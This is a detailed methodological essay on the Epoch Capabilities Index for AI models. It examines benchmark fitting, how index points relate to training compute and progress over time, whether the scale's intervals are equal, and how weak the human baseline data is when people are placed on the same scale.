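Epoch also calculates an index for each of three fields, using only benchmarks from that field. It matches these indices to the general scale based on how AI models typically perform. In Epoch's example, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well on other things.

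GPT-6 Astra had a profile of this kind when Lee compared it with Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 166 in general, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored lower in general, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. Alexander Barry, who runs the index, writes in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that Anthropic's Claude models systematically do better on software than other models at the same general level.

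The mathematics and software benchmarks are subsets of those in the general index. To be included in either field's index, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks. Because this minimum is so low, the field indices are presumably noisier than the general one.

The cybersecurity index includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so a model can have a cybersecurity score without a general one. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported scores of 171 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

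The field indices offer a common unit for human ranges in different fields. Suppose novices and experts were 20 points apart in mathematics and 10 points apart in software. Models would then need twice as much general progress to cross the human range in mathematics as to cross the one in software. But the unit depends on how AI has developed. If models had improved at mathematics twice as fast relative to everything else, the same novices and experts would be only about 10 points apart in mathematics, even though their abilities hadn't changed.

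Developers can also build private versions of the index. Anthropic used one in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a secondary summary. Its companion page, *Epoch AI*, describes a table of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The link between the public and internal results is thin, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A large collection of tests that only people had taken would create the same problem.

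### How well does one number predict the scores?

To check the original fit, Ho and colleagues compared each actual score with the score calculated from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Because the same scores were used for the fit, these values measure how well a single capability number per model summarises existing scores, not how well it would predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken.

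The prediction errors seem to differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. A separate analysis of Epoch's data found a second component with a similar pattern.

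A model's score on a single benchmark can differ widely from what its ECI would suggest. In data that Epoch AI published from an early version of the index, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning and o3-mini at its medium setting both had an ECI of 138.6. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40% and o3-mini scored 64%. At the low end, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B had an ECI of 85 and solved 35% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while Llama-2-7B had an ECI 14 points higher but solved 17%.

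Such deviations partly cancel out across many benchmarks, but a human group with two scores gets little of that benefit. Epoch's FAQ warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. This problem would be extreme for a human expert, such as a chess grandmaster or a tax lawyer, who is more specialised than almost any model.

Scores in the same data also depend heavily on test conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a large allowance for reasoning, and its score on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 36% to 78%. Epoch treated the two settings as separate test-takers. People who get three minutes per question should probably also count as separate test-takers from people who get three hours.

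### Hard benchmarks, split benchmarks and perfect scores

Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models' scores on these are close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat, so it is hard to estimate from them where the steep part begins.

Suppose a model at 160 scores 3% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is 177 if its slope is 0.21, but 203 if its slope is 0.08. A second model, at 150, could help show which slope is right, but its expected score is 0.4% in the first case and 1.4% in the second, and noise can easily hide that difference. If a group of experts scores 90% on the same benchmark, their score puts them at 187 with the steeper slope and 231 with the shallower one.

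Until models reach the middle of a benchmark's range, the experts' position depends largely on a guess about the benchmark's slope. If the estimated difficulty is too high, the experts' position will also be too high, and the human range will be too long. This matters most for top experts, because the tests that can challenge them are often those where models have scored lowest.

The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are divided. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit treats each half as a full benchmark, so the same questions count twice as much. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting individual questions instead, which would remove this problem but requires data that many benchmarks lack. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so "general" capability on this scale leans the same way.

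Some scores overstate what a model can do. Developers may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It has no similar remedy for developers who train their models towards particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. People whose scores match those of the open-weight models would then also look more capable than they are.

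The Bayesian version handles perfect scores rather arbitrarily. A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes any score above 99.9% to 99.9% and any score below 0.1% to 0.1%. Tim H (2026) drew attention to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, six days after Epoch's newsletter described the new method.

Epoch's formulas make it possible to work out why the cut-off matters. Take a benchmark with σ_b of 10 percentage points and a model that answered everything correctly, and ask how strongly that result favours an expected score of 99% over one of 95%:

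| A score of 100% becomes | How much better 99% fits than 95% |
|---|---|
| 99% | equally well |
| 99.9% (Epoch's choice) | about 9 times better |
| 99.99% | about 80 times better |

The test result is the same in every row. The beta curve for an expected score of 99% rises steeply as it approaches 1, and the cut-off determines how far up that rise the analyst reads the curve. Expected scores of 95% and 99% are 8 index points apart on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and 21 points apart on one with WeirdML's.

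A model's position on the scale is well constrained if it has a dozen other scores. The three volunteers who answered every VPCT question correctly have only that result, so their position would depend mainly on the prior and on the cut-off Epoch happened to choose.

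## What does a distance on the axis stand for?

Suppose the Epoch index put novices in some field at 130 and experts at 150. The same 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, because Epoch chose the unit that way, but that tells most readers little about novices and experts. Readers would learn more from knowing how much extra training compute a model needs to gain those 20 points, how long developers take to achieve that gain, or how much better the experts really are. Analysts can roughly estimate the compute and the time. It is much harder to tell whether equal distances on the index are equal differences in ability, and the answer determines which comparisons between human ranges make sense.

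### Compute: how many points does a tenfold increase add?

Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability to its training compute with a straight line:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability in Rosetta units and F is training compute in FLOP. The slope k is how much capability a model gains each time ln(F) rises by one. The term b covers whatever makes training more or less efficient, such as the model's architecture and the quality of the training text. If two developers use the same amount of compute, the one with the better model has the higher b.

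Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the slope of a line through all models would include some of the gains from methods. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate k within single families, whose members share a training recipe. In their main analysis, only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. The slope was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. A line through every model with known compute has a higher slope, 0.22, as expected.

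Multiplying compute by ten raises ln(F) by 2.303, which adds 0.168 × 2.303 = 0.39 Rosetta units on average, and between 0.28 and 0.46 depending on the family. At about 24 index points per Rosetta unit, that is about 9 points, with a range of 7 to 11.

The current index allows a more direct calculation. Meta has published its models' parameter and token counts, which are enough to estimate their training compute. The table combines these estimates with Epoch AI's scores for the smallest and largest model in each family.

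| Family | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Increase in compute | ECI | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 to 65 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 13-fold | 96.0 to 109.7 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 | 2 | 10-fold | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 405 | 15 | 51-fold | 115.4 to 129.0 | 8 |

The largest LLaMA model had 65/7 times the parameters of the smallest and was trained on 1.4 times as much text, so it used 13 times the compute. The base-10 logarithm of 13 is 1.11, so a gain of 13.8 points is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute.

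These figures are somewhat higher than the 7 to 11 points in the original paper. Epoch has refitted the index since then, and the conversion factor of 24 comes from two strong models, so it may not hold for weak ones. The Llama 2 figure also depends on using only the smallest and largest models in the family. The 34-billion-parameter model has a slightly lower ECI than the 13-billion one, and a line fitted to all four models rises by 13 points per tenfold increase instead of 15. Fitting the other two families the same way leaves their figures at 12 and 8.

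Using the table's slope for Llama 2, the 20-point gap between novices and experts corresponds to about 20 times more compute (1.3 orders of magnitude). Using the slope for Llama 3.1, it corresponds to about 300 times more (2.5 orders of magnitude).

### Why the slopes differ

Part of the difference may be noise. The 90% interval for the smallest Llama 2 model runs from 89 to 105, and for the largest from 106 to 118. If the two errors were independent, the slope could be from about 5 to 25 points. The errors probably aren't independent, because both models were tested on many of the same old benchmarks, so the uncertainty may be smaller.

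The line may also flatten as it rises. Within Llama 3.1, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, but going from 70 to 405 billion adds fewer than 5. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family shows a similar pattern. If every size was trained on the same amount of text, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is about 32 points between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 15 between 1.5 and 7 billion, and 10 between 7 and 32 billion. The first figure is very uncertain, since the interval for the smallest model is 36 points wide. Flattening would help explain why Llama 3.1 has the lowest slope of the three, because its smallest model is already slightly above the largest Llama 2 model.

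A bend could mean that stronger models gain less ability from extra compute, or that one point near the top of the index represents more ability than one point near the bottom. We can't use the scores to distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters a great deal for human ranges.

Ho and colleagues could not explain the low slope of Llama 3.1. They considered distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model then benefits from the larger one's compute, so it performs better than its own compute would suggest, which flattens the line. As far as they know, Meta didn't distill the smaller Llama 3.1 models. The researchers trust this family's estimate less than the others but found no good reason to exclude it.

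All these slopes have two further limits. First, within Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Meta varied the size of the model and kept the amount of training text about the same, so the slopes measure the gain from size alone. A developer who used the extra compute to increase both size and text might get a different gain. Second, the three families score between 96 and 129 on the index, while the best model now scores 174. A human group at 160 would be more than 30 points above the highest model used to work out the conversion.

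### Better methods reduce the compute needed

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. In the equation, that means b rises over time. Among the best models at release, leaving out distilled ones, Ho and colleagues find that b rises by 0.297 Rosetta units a year. To reach a fixed capability, a developer therefore needs less compute each year by a factor of:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

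The plausible range is from a factor of 1 a year, which is no progress, to a factor of 50. Most of that uncertainty comes from the slope, k. The central estimate is a factor of 4 a year with the slope from Llama 2 and 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods have to account for more of the improvement.

Ho and colleagues also tried to measure the gains directly, by finding newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The results ranged from a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They consider this method unreliable and give GPT-5 as an example. It came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a month's progress, the annual factor would be 5¹², or more than 200 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 a year for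 the gains, from a 2024 study, and adds that the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

On Ho and colleagues' average slope, compute and better methods have contributed about equally to progress. Fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.27 Rosetta units a year, and better methods add about 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 units a year by which the best models have improved, but some agreement is expected because Ho and colleagues found b by subtracting the effect of compute from capability.

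For a human range, it makes a large difference whether methods stay fixed. By the equation, the compute needed at the experts' level, divided by the compute needed at the novices' level, is:

F(experts) / F(novices) = exp((C(experts) − C(novices)) / k)

The ratio does not depend on b. If better methods only raise b, they reduce the compute needed at both levels by the same factor. Twenty index points equal 0.84 Rosetta units, so with the average k the ratio is about 150.

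In practice, developers improve their methods while their models cover this distance. At 0.55 units a year, the best models take about 18 months to gain the 0.84 units between novices and experts. Over that time, methods that improve sixfold a year reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 15. The model that reaches the experts' level therefore needs only about 10 times as much compute as the earlier model that reached the novices' level, instead of the 150 times it would need with fixed methods.

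Better methods might also change k. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from new methods depend on how much compute a developer uses. It estimates an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in earlier work. At the compute levels of 2023, 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and amount of text. In very small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's new methods might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

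If methods help large models more than small ones, k rises over time, and the human range in compute shrinks even when methods stay fixed at each date. If k rose by half, the 150-fold range would shrink to 28-fold. Ho and colleagues assume that k is constant because they had too little data to test this.

### Time: how fast do models cover the distance?

The rate of 0.55 Rosetta units a year, or about 13 index points, has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues checked it by dropping random sets of benchmarks and refitting the scale 100 times, which gave almost the same range. But progress wasn't steady. When they let the rate change once, the change came in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change on the index, with about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after.

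Epoch AI later divided the trend by kind of model instead of by date. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since then, while the best models without reasoning gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The trend line for reasoning models also starts almost 5 points above the other in September 2024, so the new models brought a sudden jump as well as faster progress.

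Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this acceleration was real. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three measures, including the index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, although several upward-bending curves did nearly as well. On the fourth, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line did best. The analysts suggest WeirdML differs because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't trained for. They also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

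At 14 points a year, models cover the 20 points between the novices and the experts in 17 months. At 6 points a year, they take 40 months. The best models actually went from 130 to 150 in less than 14 months, because the jump to reasoning models happened during that time.

The width of a human range in years therefore depends on where the range lies on the scale. The best models took 18 months to go from 126 (GPT-4) to 137 (o1-mini), but later took only 10 months to go from 150 (GPT-5) to 162 (Claude Fable 5). If the novices and experts in one field matched the first pair of models, and those in another field matched the second pair, the first field's range would seem wider in years, although it is slightly narrower in points.

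The pace may be changing again. The trend for reasoning models, fitted to data up to the summer of 2026, passes through 168 in mid-November, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model is 174. Bogaart and colleagues report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which puts the model about five months ahead of the trend. One model at the edge of the interval is weak evidence of a new acceleration, but if the faster pace continues, models will cross the human ranges high on the scale in less time than the trend implies.

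The pace also differs between fields. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated as much elsewhere. Anthropic's private version of the index differs from Epoch's. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version has more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the high end. A rate of 14 points a year would be a poor guide to how long models need to go from novice to expert in nursing, for example.

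### Ability: are the points equally far apart?

On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit always stands for the same amount. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI, including the Epoch index, is an interval scale of capability.

Lewis splits the problem into two steps. The first goes from a test result to the quantity the test measures, and the second goes from that quantity to what people care about. Both steps are easy for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. The second step is harder for football, because a stopwatch measures how fast a footballer runs, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. The two steps often preserve rankings, since the person who does better on the test usually performs better too,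 but they preserve distances only if the relationship at each step is extremely close.

The link function determines the distances on the index. Besides the logistic curve, Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

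This choice can reverse a comparison between human ranges. Suppose the weak and strong groups in one field score 50% and 75% on their benchmark, while those in another field score 75% and 95% on a benchmark with the same slope:

| Link function | First field (50% to 75%) | Second field (75% to 95%) | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 1.1 logits | 1.8 logits | Second field |
| Straight line | 25 percentage points | 20 percentage points | First field |

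Lewis considers the choice of curve a relatively minor problem for AI models because it mainly affects small gaps between neighbours. A model with a dozen scores usually has several in the middle of the percentage range, where the two curves are similar. The choice affects human groups more, because they have few scores and many are close to 100%.

### Rasch scaling and Mokken scaling

Psychometricians can strengthen the case for equal intervals by making stronger assumptions, or they can assume less and give up on intervals. The Rasch model assumes that every item has the same slope, so one more unit of ability multiplies a test-taker's odds of success by the same factor on every item, easy or hard. The unit's meaning then doesn't depend on the choice of test. Chess ratings work in the same way. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%, whether both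 are beginners or grandmasters.

The Epoch index lacks this property because its slopes vary between benchmarks. Ten more index points multiply the odds of success by about 2 on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but by about 8 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. Someone could try to assemble benchmarks with equal slopes, though Lewis thinks this would be very difficult. Even then, the scale would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. A person who doubles their odds on a mathematics test hasn't necessarily become twice as good at mathematics.

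Mokken scaling makes the weaker assumption that a more capable test-taker never has a lower expected score, and it leaves the shape of the curve open. Real benchmarks can meet that condition more easily, but the result is only a ranking, because an analyst could stretch one part of the scale and compress another and the scores would fit just as well. Lewis concludes that Rasch scaling gives exact distances but measures the wrong thing, while Mokken scaling measures the right thing but gives only an order. The index falls between the two and has some of both problems.

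Lewis traces the objection to the psychologist Joel Michell, who criticises psychometricians for assuming that mental abilities are quantities and then building that assumption into their models. One of Michell's puzzles concerns perfect test questions, which everyone above a certain ability answers correctly and everyone below it gets wrong. A set of such questions ranks people without error but contains no information about how far apart the questions are. Distances in item response theory come from imperfect questions, which people near the threshold sometimes get right and sometimes wrong. It seems strange that making the questions perfect should remove the distances between them.

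Lewis suggests a possible answer. If ability is a probability of success, the pattern of successes and failures carries information that an all-or-nothing question lacks. This works only if the failures reflect ability rather than random disturbances in the testing.

The closest human equivalent of the problem is vertical scaling, in which schools link tests for different age groups so that teachers can follow pupils' growth over several years. According to Lewis, the results depend heavily on the statistical method. Pupils seem to learn faster as they get older under one method and more slowly under another, and there is little evidence to show which is right. Human ability tests can draw on hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered, whereas the index covers a similarly wide span of ability with a few dozen benchmarks and many missing scores.

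On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that the oldest models are misplaced on the scale because data on them is sparse. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the distances follow from the statistical model and need not match anyone's impressions.

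### Benchmarks designed around current models

Benchmark designers want tests that separate the models available at the time. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that this can distort even a scale built from many benchmarks. If several models have similar capabilities, designers have a reason to write more tests at that level, and the combined scale may then exaggerate small differences there. Vaintrob also doubts that the distortions cancel out, because benchmarks resemble each other. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

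Lewis applies this argument to the acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which those models do best. The new benchmarks may have shifted the meaning of "general capability" towards these strengths, so part of the acceleration may reflect a change in the tests. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty on large values in Epoch's original fit. WeirdML has a shallow slope and shows no acceleration, which also fits this explanation.

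Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may simply separate models better, in which case the fit would adjust their slopes and still put the models in the right places. The fitted slopes of old benchmarks might also be too shallow, because most results come from recent models that score near the maximum on them.

Designers didn't tune these tests to measure differences between people. A benchmark that spreads out the models of 2025 may give similar scores to everyone from a good student to a professor, or separate them by a skill that matters little in their field.

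### What supports the index's intervals?

Epoch AI's answers to common questions describe the scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This holds by construction in the statistical model, because both gains raise the logit by the same amount on any given benchmark. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points, so a model's economic value, for example, could grow much faster than its score.

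Someone discussing Epoch AI's announcement argued that if AI progress is steady, the index is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) to be linear. But analysts use the index to find out whether progress is steady, so they can't justify the scale by assuming that it is.

Robustness tests offer better support. The broad picture for AI models barely changed when Ho and colleagues used a different benchmark as the fixed reference. They also estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements and from benchmarks that developers don't report. The estimates from reported benchmarks were only 0.12 Rosetta units (about 3 index points) higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So developers' choice of which benchmarks to target doesn't seem to have distorted the scale much.

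Lewis agrees that a different link function would not change the broad picture. Replacing each model's score with its rank barely changes the overall pattern, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. This is weak evidence for equal intervals, because any fairly even spread of scores would give a high correlation. Ranks would also be a poor scale of progress, because a developer could appear to make rapid progress by releasing a hundred slightly better models instead of one much better one.

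Lewis also accepts that people can roughly order some distances without a proper unit. Most people would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Similarly, capability is probably closer to linear in index points than in an absurd transformation of them, such as their 250th power.

### Which comparisons of human ranges need equal intervals?

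Many claims about people require only a correct order, which doesn't change however the scale is stretched. The table sorts some invented claims by what they require, assuming that people and models have positions on the same scale.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Expert chemists are more capable than GPT-5 at chemistry. | Order |
| The human range in chemistry lies entirely inside the range in mathematics, so it is narrower. | Order |
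| Models took two years to go from novice to expert level. | Order and release dates |
| A model family needs 100 times more compute to go from novice to expert level. | Order, and models of known compute at both levels |
| The human range in mathematics is twice as wide as in chemistry. | Equal intervals |

Suppose novices are at 120 and experts at 150 in chemistry, while novices are at 110 and experts at 160 in mathematics. Mathematics has the wider range however an analyst stretches the scale, because the range from 110 to 160 contains the range from 120 to 150. If chemistry instead ran from 100 to 120 and mathematics from 140 to 170, it would be less certain which range was wider. Mathematics would be 1.5 times as wide in index points, but chemistry would have the wider range if a point between 100 and 120 represented, on average, more than 1.5 times as much ability as a point between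 140 and 170.

Measuring a range in compute or time avoids this problem, because stretching the scale moves people and models together. The novices and the experts each match the same model as before, and those two models' compute and release dates don't change. The link function still matters when the people and the models took different tests, because it then helps determine which models the people match.

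But which of two ranges is wider can depend on whether they are measured in compute or time. The Llama families suggest that gaining a point requires more compute higher on the scale, while the trend in the best models shows that it has taken less time there. If both patterns hold more generally, and two human ranges have the same width in index points, the higher one would be wider in compute and narrower in years.

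## Where do people land when they are added to the index?

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added five groups of people to the scale that Ho and colleagues had built for AI models. It entered each group as another model, with a row of published test scores. The groups came out in the expected order, with crowd workers at the bottom and champions at the top. But their positions depend on only 14 human scores, and the order does not hold when the analysis includes tests that people find easy.

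### Five groups entered as if they were models

The Lab pooled published human baselines into five tiers and counts each tier as one test-taker. Average Human covers crowd workers and other people without special training. Skilled Generalist covers well-educated people who aren't specialists in the subject, and Domain Expert covers specialists. Top Performer covers a few exceptional individuals, and Committee of Domain Experts covers results from experts working as a group.

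These tiers follow the loose labels that researchers usually give their participants, for example "crowd workers" or "PhD-level specialists". The Lab would have preferred finer divisions, such as one between second-year PhD students and senior researchers, but found too few consistently labelled scores.

The main analysis leaves out 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and have been hard for AI models. The rest are mostly technical and scientific tests. On these, the Lab got the following positions, in Rosetta units:

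| Human tier | Capability | Models at a similar level | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | The original LLaMA family (rough estimate) | Late 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.54) | 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | Slightly above GPT-5 (2.81) | Almost reached by March 2026 |
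| Top Performer | 4.53 | None; far above GPT-5 | Forecast for October 2027 |

GPT-5 is at 2.81 here but at 2.65 in the original paper, so the two fits have slightly different units. The distance between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5, which appear in both, suggests that one of the Lab's units equals at least 18 points on the Epoch index, compared with 24 for an original Rosetta unit. A conversion factor between 18 and 24 would put the Average Human at 96 to 109 on the index, the Committee at about 153, and the Top Performer at 181 to 191. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 is well above the Committee but below the Top Performer.

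To forecast when models would reach the top tier, the Lab extended a straight line through the three best models at each date. The line reaches the Top Performer in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Epoch's trend of 14 index points a year gives a similar answer, with models covering the remaining 7 to 17 points between about May 2027 and February 2028. Both calculations take the Top Performer's position from the same fit, so their agreement is evidence only about how fast models are improving.

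### Fourteen scores

The table lists every human score behind the five positions.

| Human tier | Benchmark | Score | Who took the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | MMLU | 34.5% | Crowd workers |
| Average Human | ScienceQA (school science) | 88.4% | Crowd workers with at least a high-school education who had passed qualifying questions |
| Average Human | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 79.7% | No details given |
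| Skilled Generalist | GPQA Diamond | 21.9% | People with or working towards PhDs in other fields |
| Skilled Generalist | GSM8K | 96.8% | Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree who had passed an exam |
| Skilled Generalist | MATH | 40% | One computer science PhD student |
| Skilled Generalist | OSWorld (tasks on a computer) | 72.4% | Computer science students who didn't know the software |
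| Domain Expert | GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | People with or working towards PhDs in the field |
| Domain Expert | GPQA Diamond | 69.7% | PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited |
| Domain Expert | MMLU | 89.8% | Nobody; the benchmark's creators estimated the score |
| Committee of Domain Experts | FrontierMath | 35% | Teams drawn from 40 mathematics undergraduates and specialists |
| Committee of Domain Experts | PRBench Finance (professional reasoning) | 79.6% | Experts, judged by how often they agreed with each other |
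| Top Performer | MATH | 90% | One three-time Olympiad gold medallist |
| Top Performer | GeoBench (locating photographs) | 90% | The top player |

Three of the scores each come from one person. The 79.6% for PRBench Finance measures agreement between experts, not test performance, so the Committee has only one real score. That score, 35% on FrontierMath, is the share of problems that at least one team solved in four and a half hours, with internet access. Adding more teams would probably raise it, even if no team became better at mathematics.

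The two MATH scores are probably too high. Both people answered questions from all five levels of difficulty, but the Lab entered their overall scores as scores on Level 5, the hardest. A student who scores 40% overall would presumably score lower on Level 5 alone.

Only three pairs of tiers have any of these benchmarks in common. Average Humans and Domain Experts share MMLU, Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts share GPQA Diamond, and Skilled Generalists and Top Performers share MATH. For every other pair, the distance between the tiers comes entirely from the scores of AI models that took both groups' tests. This includes the distance of 0.99 units between Average Humans and Skilled Generalists, the distance between Domain Experts and Top Performers, and every distance involving the Committee.

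Even people in the same tier can differ quite a bit. The crowd workers who took ScienceQA had to meet an educational requirement and pass qualifying questions, so they may well have been more capable than those who took MMLU. The Lab adds that the studies differ in sample size, pay, time limits and the tools participants could use.

It also cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who concluded that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They propose a checklist for future studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, similarly asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences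 from the test the AI models took.

The Lab's one-line descriptions of its 14 baselines give the number of participants for only four, three of which had only one participant, and a time limit only for FrontierMath. Some of the original papers give more detail, but an analyst can't add a time limit or more participants to a finished study.

### Placing the experts by hand

The Domain Expert tier can illustrate how much one score affects a position. It has two results on GPQA Diamond, 81.2% and 69.7%, from two groups of qualified people. The formula from the two-parameter model, C = D + logit(p) / a, converts each score to a position. This example uses invented values for GPQA Diamond, a difficulty D of 2.0 and a slope a of 2 per Rosetta unit, which put the average of the two scores close to the Lab's figure of 2.54.

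| Score used | Logit | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 81.2% | 1.46 | 2.73 |
| 69.7% | 0.83 | 2.42 |
| 75.5% (average of the two) | 1.12 | 2.56 |

Choosing one group of experts instead of the other moves the tier by 0.31 units. That is more than the distance between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and about seven months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The experts are above Gemini 2.5 Pro with the higher score and below it with the lower one. If the benchmark's slope were 1 instead of 2, the tier would move twice as far.

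The Top Performer's position is even less robust. Small models can now score 94% on the hardest MATH problems, so the medallist's 90% can't explain why this tier sits so far above GPT-5. Its position must come mostly from the other score, which one champion achieved in a contest to identify places from photographs.

Least squares explains why the MATH score has so little influence. Suppose, again using invented values, that MATH has a difficulty of 1.8 and a slope of 3, while GeoBench has a difficulty of 2.33 and a slope of 1.

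| Position of the Top Performer | Expected MATH score (actual 90%) | Expected GeoBench score (actual 90%) | Sum of squared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.53 | 90% | 55% | about 1,225 |
| 4.53 | 100% | 90% | about 100 |

At 4.53, the expected MATH score is 10 points too high, and that error can't grow because no score exceeds 100%. At 2.53, the expected GeoBench score is off by 35 points. The fit therefore keeps the tier near 4.53, despite the error on MATH.

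If the champion had scored 95% on GeoBench instead of 90%, the GeoBench position would rise from 4.53 to 5.27. At 85%, it would fall to 4.06. The increase equals 16 months of progress at 0.55 units a year, which is longer than the ten-month interval around the forecast date. An interval that included the uncertainty in the human scores would be much wider.

### The average person above the experts

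When the Lab kept all 38 benchmarks, the Average Human rose above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. It is implausible that crowd workers are more capable than specialists with PhDs, so something must be wrong with the data or the scale.

The extra benchmarks add four high scores for the Average Human: 77% on ARC-AGI, 92% on OpenBookQA (a science test), 83.7% on SimpleBench (trick questions about everyday situations), and 100% on VPCT. They add no scores for the Skilled Generalist or the Domain Expert, whose positions still depend on tests such as GPQA Diamond, where Skilled Generalists scored below chance.

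Epoch's published figures for ARC-AGI show how strong the effect is. With a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 per index point, a score of 77% corresponds to:

145.4 + 1.21 / 0.21 ≈ 151

That position is one point above GPT-5. On MMLU, crowd workers scored 34.5%, close to the 36% of LLaMA-7B, which is at 96 on the index. The other test therefore places the Average Human 55 points higher than MMLU does, a wider gap than the one between LLaMA-7B and GPT-5. The Average Human's single fitted position depends on how many tests of each kind are in the table.

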